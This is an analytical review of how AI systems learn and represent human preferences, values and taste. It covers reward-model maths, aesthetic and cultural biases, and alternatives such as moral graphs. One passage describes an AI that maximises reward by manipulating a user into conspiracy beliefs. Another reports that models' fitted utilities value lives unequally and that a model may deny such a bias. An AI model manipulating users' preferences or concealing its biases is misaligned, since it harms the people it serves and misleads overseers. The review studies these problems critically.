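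Hanson judges a change in values by whether it helps a culture survive and grow. This evolutionary standard may conflict with everything that people in the culture want. The sect could take over the world without producing any music, and by this standard it would have succeeded. Hanson can fairly reply that nobody will serve the values of an extinct culture. But cultures also spread by persuasion, as a choir of childless singers does when it recruits other people's children. Falling birth rates have many possible causes besides drift, including contraception and better-paid work for women. Fernández and Fogli's more reliable result suggests that norms about family size pass from parents to daughters, as Hanson's account requires, but evidence from a single generation can't show that the norms are drifting.

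### Machines that can change preferences

MacAskill and Hanson write about change over centuries, but an AI system could influence one user's preferences in an afternoon. Carroll and colleagues modify the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI can alter. In their simplest example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He hates the idea, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100. After three, the total is 100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of Bob's rewards, each based on his preferences at the time, will convert him.

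Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either encourages influence that people might not want or is too cautious to be much use. Five of them are:

- Judge each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Systems that learn to maximise clicks do roughly this, and it leads them to convert him.
- Judge everything by the preferences he ends up with. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback. It gives the AI a free hand, because Bob's earlier objections no longer count.
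- Judge everything by the preferences he starts with. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the AI will keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to recover.
- Judge by the preferences he would have developed without the AI. This avoids freezing his views, but gives up any improvement that the AI could have helped him to make.
- Act only if each of his possible selves would rate the result at least as highly as if the AI had done nothing. In Bob's case, that leaves doing nothing.

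The examples show that each rule can fail even when the designers know exactly what the person wants at every moment and how those wants will change. They are tiny and use invented numbers, so they can't show how often real systems behave like this.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome. Suppose the system plays Renaissance masses to a man who would rather it didn't. As in Bob's case, the first earns −100, but the man acquires the taste and each later one earns 100. Anyone who calls this education but calls Bob's case manipulation must be relying on something the figures leave out, such as whether the man can now hear a wrong entry in the tenor line or only believes more falsehoods.

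## What AI systems trained on preferences do with culture and taste

Companies train chatbots and image generators with reward models fitted to people's choices, so they don't need a theory of why anyone likes a painting or a hymn. Hundreds of millions of people read or look at the results, which makes these systems an unusually large test of what happens when someone acts on a utility model of taste.

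### From picks to scores

Suppose raters compare two recordings of the same hymn, X with a full orchestra and Y unaccompanied. A reward model gives them scores r(X) and r(Y). It treats the chance that a rater picks X as the logistic function of the difference:

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(X) − r(Y)]))

Equal scores make the two picks equally likely. If X leads by two points, 88 per cent of raters should pick it.

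Both scores can start at any value, such as zero. Whenever a rater picks X, the training program raises X's score a little and lowers Y's, and it does the reverse when a rater picks Y. The adjustment is larger when the model had given the pick a lower probability. The scores settle when the predicted share of picks matches the actual share. If a share p of raters pick X, this happens when X's score exceeds Y's by ln(p/(1 − p)). In a real reward model, a neural network computes the scores from the recordings, so each adjustment also changes the scores of similar recordings, including unrated ones.

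Now suppose there are two audiences. Nine in ten of audience A prefer X, but only one in ten of audience B do.

| Who rates the recordings | Share who pick X | X's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 90% | 2.20 |
| B only | 10% | −2.20 |
| Half A, half B | 50% | 0 |
| 70% A, 30% B | 66% | 0.66 |

(The two 66s in the last row are a coincidence.)

If 90 per cent of audience A prefers version X, 90 per cent of audience B prefers version Y, and each audience supplies half the raters, the two versions get the same score. They would also get the same score if nobody could hear any difference between them, so equal scores don't show that listeners are indifferent. When A supplies 70 per cent of the raters, a system that maximises the score plays X to everybody. If the public has the same mix, 66 per cent of listeners hear the version they prefer. Playing X to A and Y to B would raise that to 90 per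 cent.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which audience a rater belongs to. The paper proves that, given enough comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer an output to each of the others.

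Scoring recordings by how often they win comparisons can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 raters in 100 rank X first, Y second and a third recording, Z, last, while the other 40 rank Y first, Z second and X last. Most raters prefer X to Y, but Y gets the higher score because it wins 70 per cent of its comparisons and X wins 60 per cent. Y's share is higher because everybody prefers it to Z. If Z had not been in the rating session, X would have scored higher than Y.

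Training the system on the scores then exaggerates any lead they contain. Developers usually maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the system's earlier behaviour, with a number β setting the penalty's strength. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if the system used to produce X and Y equally often, the best policy produces them in the ratio (p/(1 − p)) to the power 1/β, where p is the share of people who prefer X. Typical values of β lie between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, if people prefer X by 66 to 34, the system produces X about 760 times as often as Y, or about 99.9 per cent of the time. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which real systems only approach.

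### Deliberately ugly pictures

In image generation, reward models' scores can reflect a rather narrow idea of beauty. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add qualities that raters usually mark down, such as bad lighting or clashing colours. They generated one picture from each original caption and one from its altered version, then checked which picture several reward models scored higher against the altered caption.

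HPSv3, a recent reward model, gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the caption only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. CLIP and BLIP, two older programs that match pictures to text and have no training on preferences, got 91 and 96.5 per cent right, so the captions were not too difficult. But PickScore, which was trained on preferences, got 85 per cent right, about the same as GPT-5, so preference training doesn't always produce a bias this strong.

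The same reward model, HPSv3, did badly with unhappy faces. When the caption called for anger, it scored the angry version of a face above the happy one only 19 per cent of the time. Developers use such scores to train generators. DanceFlux, for example, is the generator Flux Dev with further training, partly on scores from an earlier HPS model. On a measure of how well a face shows the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev for happy faces (0.61 against 0.50) but lower for angry ones (0.27 against 0.51).

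This is nearly a before-and-after comparison, so it is good evidence for part of the damage claim, that acting on a model of average taste made a tool worse at something artists often want. The damage was avoidable, though. Flux Krea, which is related to the same generator but was tuned to one team's own taste, scored 0.65 for anger, and Google's Nano Banana scored 0.84.

Guo and colleagues also tested 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the captions asked for the effects. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, and would have ranked tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The photographs are better evidence than the paintings because both pictures in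 each pair had the same caption, while the paintings and the generators' pictures had different captions.

The bias probably comes partly from how HPSv3's makers chose their data. They used only raters who agreed with professional artists at least 80 per cent of the time, and trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. This removes careless ratings, but also many of the raters and pairs that would have favoured unusual pictures. Raters' ordinary tastes also contribute. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), image reward models trained on human preferences favour attractive faces regardless of the caption, while CLIP, on which many of them are based, does not.

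Guo and colleagues describe the use of a single aesthetic score as value capture. Value capture in Nguyen's sense requires people to adopt the score as their own goal, and the experiments did not involve any artists who had done so.

### Scoring stories

Reward models for text are good at spotting errors, which may hide how poorly they judge style. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests this with 1,800 pairs of creative pieces, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Both pieces in a pair were grammatical, accurate and similar in length, but trained annotators had judged one more creative. Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the more creative piece 52.7 per cent of the time on average. Three others, which write out their reasoning before judging, ranged from 50 to 82 per cent.

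One of the four standard models was built to judge mathematics, which makes the near-chance average weaker evidence against the group. The best of the other three reached 63 per cent in English. The pairs included only cases where at least two of three annotators agreed, so the test measures whether a model can learn a taste that trained readers share. The best result, 82 per cent, suggests that it can. The test doesn't show whether a model could follow a disagreement between two literary traditions.

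### Sameness in AI-assisted writing

Language models often reuse the same names, settings and jobs in their stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traces these habits to preference data rather than to the much larger body of text the models first learn from. Raters may be partly responsible. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) explains that they tend to favour the more typical of two equally correct answers, so even a perfectly accurate reward model would favour conventional prose.

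Other kinds of training do not reduce variety so reliably. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that training a model to imitate examples can make its output more or less varied, whichever brings it closer to the variety in the examples. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) describes earlier controlled comparisons in which variety survived the imitation stage and dropped notably after training on human feedback. Some of the lost variety may have come from poor outputs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a study in which preference-trained models produced more variety than others when the researchers counted only good outputs.

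In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some people consult a language model for ideas before writing a very short story. Readers rated these stories as more creative than those by unaided writers, but they were also more similar to one another.

Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) came closer to isolating the cause. They had people write essays with either GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained on human feedback. Essays by different people became more alike with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied, so the similarity came mainly from the model's contributions.

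These two experiments are the most direct evidence that preference-trained systems reduce variety in what people produce, but they are far from showing that a culture has suffered. The participants wrote short pieces for researchers, and a writer with months to work might reject the obvious suggestion. Most such experiments also leave a person in charge of the writing, as *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out, so they may understate the effect when AI does most of the writing. A test of lasting damage would need to follow groups of writers for years, some with a preference-trained assistant and some without, and check whether new styles still appeared and found readers.

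### Separate scores and rewards for variety

Defenders of reward models can reply that the problem is using one score for everybody. In the hymn example, fitting a separate model to each audience would give A and B the versions they prefer. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) reports, in preliminary work, that separate reward models better fit the preferences of different groups of raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of scores for each output, which would at least show when a middling average hides disagreement.

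*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes a way to tailor answers to each person that takes fewer resources than giving everyone a separate chatbot. A shared system writes several answers, and the user's own reward model selects one.

Personal tastes are still hard to predict. In Ma, Gao and colleagues' *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models had to distinguish an answer that met one user's criteria from a competent answer that ignored them. The best model was right 76 per cent of the time on questions about lifestyle and 72 per cent on questions about art and entertainment. Reward models designed for personalisation did worse, scoring at most 60 per cent on art. But Ma and colleagues had to adapt the personalised models because the data contained only one question per person. The general models were given no information about the user, and a person who knew as little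 might not do much better.

Raters also can't express a preference for something they aren't offered. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday questions, with some answers more religious or traditional and others more secular. Their choices varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 language models gave in English matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers to the same question, on average only 15 per cent of the sets contained a traditional one, so someone who wanted a traditional answer usually couldn't have chosen one.

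The figure rose to 60 per cent when the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values". Training on preferences among these more varied answers could then steer a model towards traditional or secular values with success rates of about 70 to 90 per cent, compared with close to chance when training on the usual data. A language model supplied the preferences in this part of the study, so the results show that the method can learn a known difference between values, but not that users would be happy with the outcome.

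Developers can also reward variety directly. Slocum and colleagues split the usual penalty in two, so that one part keeps the system close to its earlier behaviour and the other rewards varied outputs. They trained a small language model this way and asked it for stories about a doctor and a relative. A model trained the usual way kept naming the doctor Amelia, while theirs varied the names and relationships with little loss of fluency. Quality began to fall when they rewarded variety too strongly.

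At one setting, the method reproduces the split among raters, so if 66 per cent prefer version X of the hymn and 34 per cent prefer Y, it plays X 66 per cent of the time. If each listener hears a version drawn at random from this mix, only 55 in 100 hear the one they prefer, compared with 66 when everybody hears X. Rewarding variety can therefore satisfy fewer people today, but it keeps Y in circulation, and some of audience A might come to like it.

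Other methods reward novelty or rarity. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one that keeps unusual, high-quality answers and another that scores novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. For images, *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) finds that combining several reward models reduces their individual biases in brightness, composition and colour.

These results count strongly against the claim that learning from preferences must erase differences in taste. They do less to show that such systems can support shared culture, such as a choir's repertoire. Thirty singers, each with an accurate reward model of their own taste, could listen to exactly what they like at home and still have no repertoire in common. Someone would have to decide that a shared repertoire matters and train the models to support it, or find out from the singers why it matters, as researchers who interview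 people about their values try to do.

### Testing models for culture

Judging whether a language model respects a culture requires a way to measure that respect. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined twenty sets of test questions. They distinguish four ways of treating culture: as knowledge of facts and customs, as shared preferences, as something people act out in particular situations, and as a source of stereotypes. They conclude that most of the prominent tests rely on facts or preferences. A model might pass such a test by identifying vespers as an evening service, even if it couldn't distinguish a rehearsal from an actual service.

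They also identify six recurring faults:

- drawing on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban
- treating countries as cultures
- letting a few annotators stand for a whole group
- reducing moral judgement to survey scales
- treating the majority's answer as correct
- removing the context of a situation

AlKhamissi and colleagues' table marks nearly every test as relying on such websites, but fewer than a third as treating countries as cultures. They chose the tests by hand, and a few were hardly meant to measure culture, including one that checks factual knowledge in 23 languages. The criticism is strongest against tests that claim to measure a culture's values, where a majority vote can make one side of an ongoing disagreement the correct answer.

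Even better questions might not give stable results. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading language models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's responses by more than countries typically differ from one another. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to give its reasons first also changed which cultural values it appeared to favour in applicants' letters.

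Khan and colleagues then told the models to answer as people from particular countries would. With a standard prompt, the models' answers differed from human answers about six times as much as different countries' answers differed from one another. An automatically improved prompt reduced this to about twice as much. Japanese people's answers would have been a better guide to Brazilians' answers than the models' answers were. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) finds that models portray different countries' values as close together, near the middle of the scale.

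This instability weakens any claim that a particular model holds Western values, or has lost them through training. A survey whose results change with the order of the answer options also can't reliably show that a model is pushing its users towards one culture's values. The models tested are now old, and later ones may answer more consistently.

### Language models' own choices

Other researchers have studied whether language models have utility functions of their own. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented these in pairs to 23 language models, which had to choose between them by answering "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with each pair in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow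 for inconsistent answers.

The fitted utilities were better at predicting choices left out of the fitting when the model was larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

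Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but added a neutral answer, which the model chose every time. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such a bias when asked outright, so the neutral answers could reflect a trained habit that masks a real bias. Either way, a test that allows only "A" or "B" can't show that preferences are complete, because the model can't report a missing preference.

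Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's ranking of outcomes affects the quality of its writing. The utilities they fitted to seven models predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then told each model that if its essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Language-model judges preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Simply telling the models to try hard produced the better work 77 per cent of the time.

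The coherence also extends beyond hypothetical questions. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and again found fewer preference cycles in more capable models.

We can learn little about human motives from these results. More capable models have more complete preferences, but no one has shown that this is true of more capable people. The people in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment were free to report gaps in their preferences, and many did. The fitted utilities also represent the models' choices only in the sense that they reproduce and predict them. Critics of utility functions never said that ranking paintings was impossible. A model that would save a Titian before a Rembrandt has such a ranking, but the ranking doesn't include a reason for the choice.

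Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models judge other people's preferences consistently. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, they asked six models how much a person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If a model answers that someone would pay £60 for one flight and £90 for another, it should also answer that £30 would make her indifferent to a swap. The answers often failed such checks by a wide margin, and no single utility function could reproduce them. An assistant that fitted one anyway would be acting on preferences that the person may never have had and that the model's own answers don't support.

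## Models that represent reasons, norms and practices

Some researchers would model the reasons, norms and practices that the singer's preferences come from, instead of fitting a utility function to her answers.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject the four preferentist theses, split a decision into three steps. A person first evaluates her options under several concepts, each with its own procedure. She then commensurates the results, which means she weighs them against one another to rank her options as far as she can. Finally, she acts on that ranking, which may be incomplete.

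The singer might evaluate her two options like this:

| Concept | What she has to work out | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Whom she has promised, and who could cover her part | Choir |
| Beauty | What the choir will sing this year, and how well | Choir |
| Security | Whether her present wages cover the rent | Job |

How she weighs these depends on her circumstances. If she is two months behind with the rent, she puts security first and ranks the job higher. If she has savings and has promised to sing at Easter, she ranks the choir higher. But if she has modest savings and has made no promise, she may find nothing that settles how much beauty should count against security. The second step then doesn't rank the choir against the job, though it may still rank both above an empty evening. An assistant that found such a gap could ask her.

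Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a model oversimplifies a concept like "reverent" if it treats it as just another feature of a performance, like tempo. To judge whether a performance is reverent, a listener has to know whether it belongs to a service and what the tradition expects there, just as a reader has to know the field to judge whether a research paper is novel. Representing this knowledge helps a model predict how people respond to changes. If the choir drops its old repertoire for film songs, the singer stays as loyal to the other altos but judges the music differently, so the model predicts that she is more likely to leave.

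However, a utility function could take the same evaluations as inputs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that it would then assume that values can always be traded off, and would not include reasons for the rates of exchange. But they don't specify how their own second step combines the evaluations, and most predictions depend on this. If the singer prefers an option only when it is better under every concept, the model will seldom rank one option above another. If each concept has a fixed weight, the model is an ordinary utility function. Any rule between these two requires evidence about how people weigh values in particular circumstances, which their choices alone may not provide.

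Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present the scheme as a description of people rather than a design for machines, and accept that habit often replaces all three steps. For example, a singer in her eleventh season picks up her folder and goes on Thursday evening without evaluating whether to go.

### Conflict and indifference

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives an example of a person with no ranking between two options. A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. He found neither option better, and learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war effort would not have changed that.

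*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes such a conflict from indifference with a model that scores the strength of the case for each option separately. The model can classify a choice as a conflict when both cases are very strong, and as indifference when both are very weak. Otherwise it selects the option with the stronger case. The singer's choice between the choir and the job would count as a conflict, and her choice between two brands of throat sweets would count as indifference.

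The model is less suited to sacred values, because it gives all of a person's priorities the same structure. In the model, the singer's refusal to sell the mass to an advertiser differs only in strength from her dislike of early starts. A modeller can instead add the refusal to the part of the model that describes how she answers questions, but the paper points out that this assumes the refusal is merely a way of behaving and not one of her fundamental commitments. The settlers and refugees who grew angrier when researchers added money to a peace deal would probably see such a refusal as a fundamental commitment.

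*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes how a person can resolve some dilemmas by refining her view of the options, without deciding how much one value counts against another. Earlier the choir scored 8 for music and 3 for money, and the job 4 and 7. Suppose the singer realises that her score for the job is an average over two rotas she had thought equally likely. One leaves her rehearsals free and scores 8 for music and 6 for money, while the other clashes with all of them and scores 0 and 8. If she can ask for the first rota, she gets as much music as the choir alone would give her and more money, so she doesn't have to weigh music against money. This is sensible advice, but it depends on a better version of some option being available, and Sartre's student could hardly have joined the Free French while staying at home with his mother.

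### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues want companies, markets and governments to use richer models too, not only personal assistants. They set three requirements for a "thick model of value":

- It should resist distortion, by distinguishing values from addictions, fads and social pressure, and a considered change of mind from mere drift.
- It should represent values, norms and roles that people share.
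- It should carry over to new situations, by keeping the justification for a value along with the value itself.

They argue that preference orderings fail on all three counts. Economists have tried to repair them by excluding choices people make when addicted or badly informed, but someone has to decide what counts as addiction or good information, and that can't be derived from the ordering. Orderings also record people's disagreements but not their reasons. Half the choir may prefer to sing in Latin because earlier generations did, and the other half in English because the congregation should understand the words. Singers who hear these reasons might agree on Latin with a printed translation, but they would have nothing to discuss if they knew only the two opposed rankings.

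Utility-maximising models also leave out the social meaning of an act. In a concert hall, clapping counts as expressing appreciation because of a constitutive rule. A modeller can explain the clapping by giving each listener a small reward for it, but the reward doesn't distinguish applause from any other habit people enjoy.

Many developers now write values as lists of plain-text principles for a language model to follow. Edelman and colleagues object that such text has too little structure to guide reasoning. In their example, a system is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Supplying the answers, refusing, and explaining the ideas without the answers could all count as helpful. Similarly, "Respect the choir's tradition" could mean keeping the Latin, keeping music that the congregation can join in, or continuing to commission a new piece every year.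 Adding another principle may also change how the system applies the first. And when people are asked for their values, they often offer slogans, which may express a considered view or only show which side they are on.

Instead, Edelman and colleagues suggest four ways of limiting what a model accepts as a value or norm:

- By its subject or form. A model might accept only what a person considers part of living well, and exclude means to other ends. Singing well would count, but earning money would not.
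- By its connection to a practice. "Choristers don't resign in Lent" would count if the choir really holds its members to it.
- By its fitness. A value might have to remain beneficial from many points of view, or a norm might have to be one that people could justify to each other.
- By improvement. A new value might have to correct an omission in an old one, or show how to balance two that conflict. Someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at respect for the other person, which explains when each should come first.

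These tests can give different results. A cathedral choir's centuries-old rule of admitting only boys would pass the test of practice, but its members might struggle to justify the rule to a girl who wanted to sing. The test of fitness has the opposite weakness for anyone who cares about culture, because it favours what many standpoints share. Honesty would pass because it is useful almost everywhere, but the test may discard one cathedral's custom of singing the psalm before the anthem as a local preference.

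Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues reply that they restrict only the form of values, as a grammar restricts the form of sentences without dictating what people say. This is not quite true of their first test, since a miser would regard the exclusion of wealth as a judgement on his way of life. Their better reply is that preference methods involve the same decision but leave it implicit. Nobody can ask about every comparison, and a researcher who asks the singer about pay and hours but never about repertoire has already decided what matters. Making the decision openly at least allows people to contest it. They may still find it hard to agree, as happened when Smart and colleagues sorted papers into thick and thin.

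Edelman and colleagues' own comparison of the approaches describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations".

### Moral graph elicitation

The most developed implementation comes from three of the same researchers, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman. Their 2024 paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, defines a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, where attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for a real conversation, but only the second check expresses something she values.

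Participants first consider how a chatbot should answer a difficult question. If a singer with a job offer asked the question, a participant might start with a slogan, such as "never let people down". A language model acting as interviewer then asks the participant what she paid attention to when she last faced such a choice, or what someone she admires would pay attention to. The conversation might produce a "values card" that lists promises other people have planned around, parts that nobody else can cover, and chances to give early warning. She can edit the card until she is satisfied.

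The system then looks for pairs of cards in which one value might improve on the other, and GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from the old value to the new one. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. The researchers count someone as wiser if the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it with other concerns, so that the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. If most participants who judge a pair agree that the person became wiser, the pair becomes a link in the "moral graph".

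To find the best value for a situation, the researchers use PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, which passes each value's score on to the values that people judged wiser. Suppose participants judge "keep your promises" wiser than three other values, and "give honest notice of what you can do" wiser than "keep your promises". Keeping promises was judged wiser in three direct comparisons and honest notice in only one, but with the usual settings honest notice scores 0.38 and keeping promises 0.34. Ranking honest notice higher is reasonable only if "wiser" is transitive, and Klingefjord and colleagues say that more research is needed on whether it is.

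They tried the process on 500 people, representative of Americans in age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a boy who refused to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Of the participants, 97 per cent ended up with a values card, and the graph had 85 values and 100 links. About 89 per cent felt the process represented them well. After seeing one value that others had judged wiser than theirs and one they had judged less wise, 89 per cent also thought their own had ended up in a fair place. The researchers left about 4 per cent of conflicts unresolved.

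These are impressive figures for a question about abortion, but they measure how people felt about the process. The evidence that the graph captures wisdom is weaker. The 500 participants judged three stories each, which gives 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per link on average. GPT-4 also wrote every story so that the change looked like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model may introduce bias. They could measure this by showing half the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person changes in the opposite direction.

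Participants approved of cards written for a different question as often as cards written for their own, about 38 per cent of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values carry over to new situations, but it could also be because the system had selected cards that resembled what each participant had already said, or because the cards were vague enough to fit any question. The researchers also report that "informed autonomy", the value most common among women who had considered an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part. This may show that the method gives weight to experience, but it is only one value on one question.

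An interview can also record reasons that played no part in a choice. In experiments, patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated confidently explained their actions with reasons they had made up afterwards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply to this kind of worry that a reason can justify an action even if it did not cause it. This is a good answer if an assistant's task is to learn what the singer would stand by, but not if its task is to predict whether she will turn up.

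Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the fairness of methods that ask communities to state their values, because the communities must do the work and the result may depend on what resources they have for discussion. A cathedral choir with a secretary and a mailing list would probably get its customs recorded, while six elderly singers who know a village's funeral songs might not, even though their practice is more likely to disappear.

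### What does someone like me do?

A chorister usually stands for the Magnificat without consulting any values. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) base their account of people on this kind of behaviour. They borrow three questions from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

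In their model, a person answers these questions roughly as a language model continues a text, without ever calculating how good each option is. When the job offer arrives, the singer's memory supplies whatever seems relevant, perhaps that she has sung alto for eleven years and that choristers don't resign in Lent. A predictive network, which she has acquired mostly from her culture, completes the pattern, and she declines. A request from the conductor to stay until Sunday would affect only this decision, but the rule about Lent will affect many. After enough repetition, the network absorbs the rule, and she follows it without recalling it.

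Leibo and colleagues define a norm by a group's conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. Some norms are explicit, like the rule about Lent. Others are implicit, such as how long a choir should stay silent after the last chord, which the singers may all recognise but be unable to state. Many norms are arbitrary, in that the group could have settled on something else, but people may still care about them intensely. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious conflict over whether to make the sign of the cross with two fingers or three, in which dissenters accepted persecution rather than change their practice.

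The theory suits ritual better than most utility models do, because it starts from the practice and treats the individual as someone who has learned it. The dissenters are harder to explain than they seem, because they refused the new gesture even though the authorities disapproved of their refusal. A defender of the theory can say that they followed the norms of a smaller group, but must then explain why that group's approval mattered more to them. Many dissenters would have answered that the old gesture was right.

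The theory also offers an account of how tastes form. Leibo and colleagues imagine someone who remembers many happy hours of sixteenth-century Mongolian folk music and few of electronic dance music, and concludes that she is the kind of person who prefers folk music. A singer who joined the choir for company could come to love polyphony in the same way. Behaviour causes preferences in this account, the reverse of a simple utility model. But the explanation depends on the remembered hours having been happy. Shop assistants hear the same Christmas songs every December, and few of them conclude that they like the songs. The theory therefore still needs something that marks some memories as good, which is usually called reward.

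Leibo and colleagues think their theory is simpler than theories based on reward, because nobody has to specify a reward function. They do not claim that it fits the facts better, since they think both kinds of theory are general enough to fit everything. Not having to specify a reward function is an advantage, because modellers often get them wrong. But the theory needs a network that has already absorbed a culture's common sense, and it assumes that the network's choices will reflect "reasonably sensible and stable preferences". It therefore still relies on preferences, even though the modeller no longer has to write them down. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) restates the theory and rejects the need for preference orderings as well as rewards.

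A related experiment suggests that the simplest version of such a model is incomplete. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used simulated people, driven by language models, to try to reproduce a finding that people place more trust in those who punish selfishness. The simulated people at first trusted everyone equally. They matched the human pattern only after the researchers added a step that made them consider what their partner's past behaviour implied. Adding a component after a failure is normal in modelling, but it is also what Leibo and colleagues criticise reward theorists for doing. The test required only that the effect be statistically significant and in the same direction as in humans, not the same size.

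Leibo and colleagues are more optimistic about plain text than Edelman and colleagues are. Researchers once worried about how to specify that a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Leibo and colleagues argue that a system built on a language model can already distinguish the two, and that its owner can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. This seems right where people largely agree on what a role requires. An assistant told to act "as a good chorister would" could work out that it shouldn't book a dentist's appointment during evensong. The instruction would help less if the choir disagreed about whether a good chorister sings film songs.

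### Whether a utility function comes back in

A defender of utility maximisation can describe any of these models with a utility function. If the pattern-completion model has the singer choose the choir 80 per cent of the time and the job 20 per cent, the defender can set each option's utility to the natural logarithm of its probability. The choir's utility is then higher by ln 4, or about 1.39, and the usual rule for noisy choice, with β = 1, reproduces both probabilities exactly. This works for any set of probabilities above zero, but the defender needs new utilities whenever the situation changes, and has to get them from the model being described.

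The moral graph leads back to a score more directly. Klingefjord and colleagues want developers to be able to turn it into a training objective, and suggest, among other options, training a reward model on the order of the values. A chatbot trained this way would still learn to maximise a number, but the number would come from people's judgements about which values are wiser. If the chatbot advised the singer to give honest notice, she could look up the values card behind the advice, see which value people had judged it wiser than, and dispute the judgement. With an ordinary reward model, she could learn only that raters tended to like such answers. This is a reason to use thick models as targets for an assistant, whether or not they predict behaviour any better.

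The 2024 study did not include a model trained on a moral graph. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, which was to generate synthetic data and fine-tune an open-source model.

None of the three questions in the American trial concerned art or ritual, and the folk music and the sign of the cross serve only as illustrations. Researchers could run a manageable test with a choir. They could record thirty singers' choices for a year, interview them about what they attend to when they choose, and wait for a new conductor to change the repertoire. They could then compare predictions of who would leave based on the choices alone with predictions based on both the choices and the interviews.
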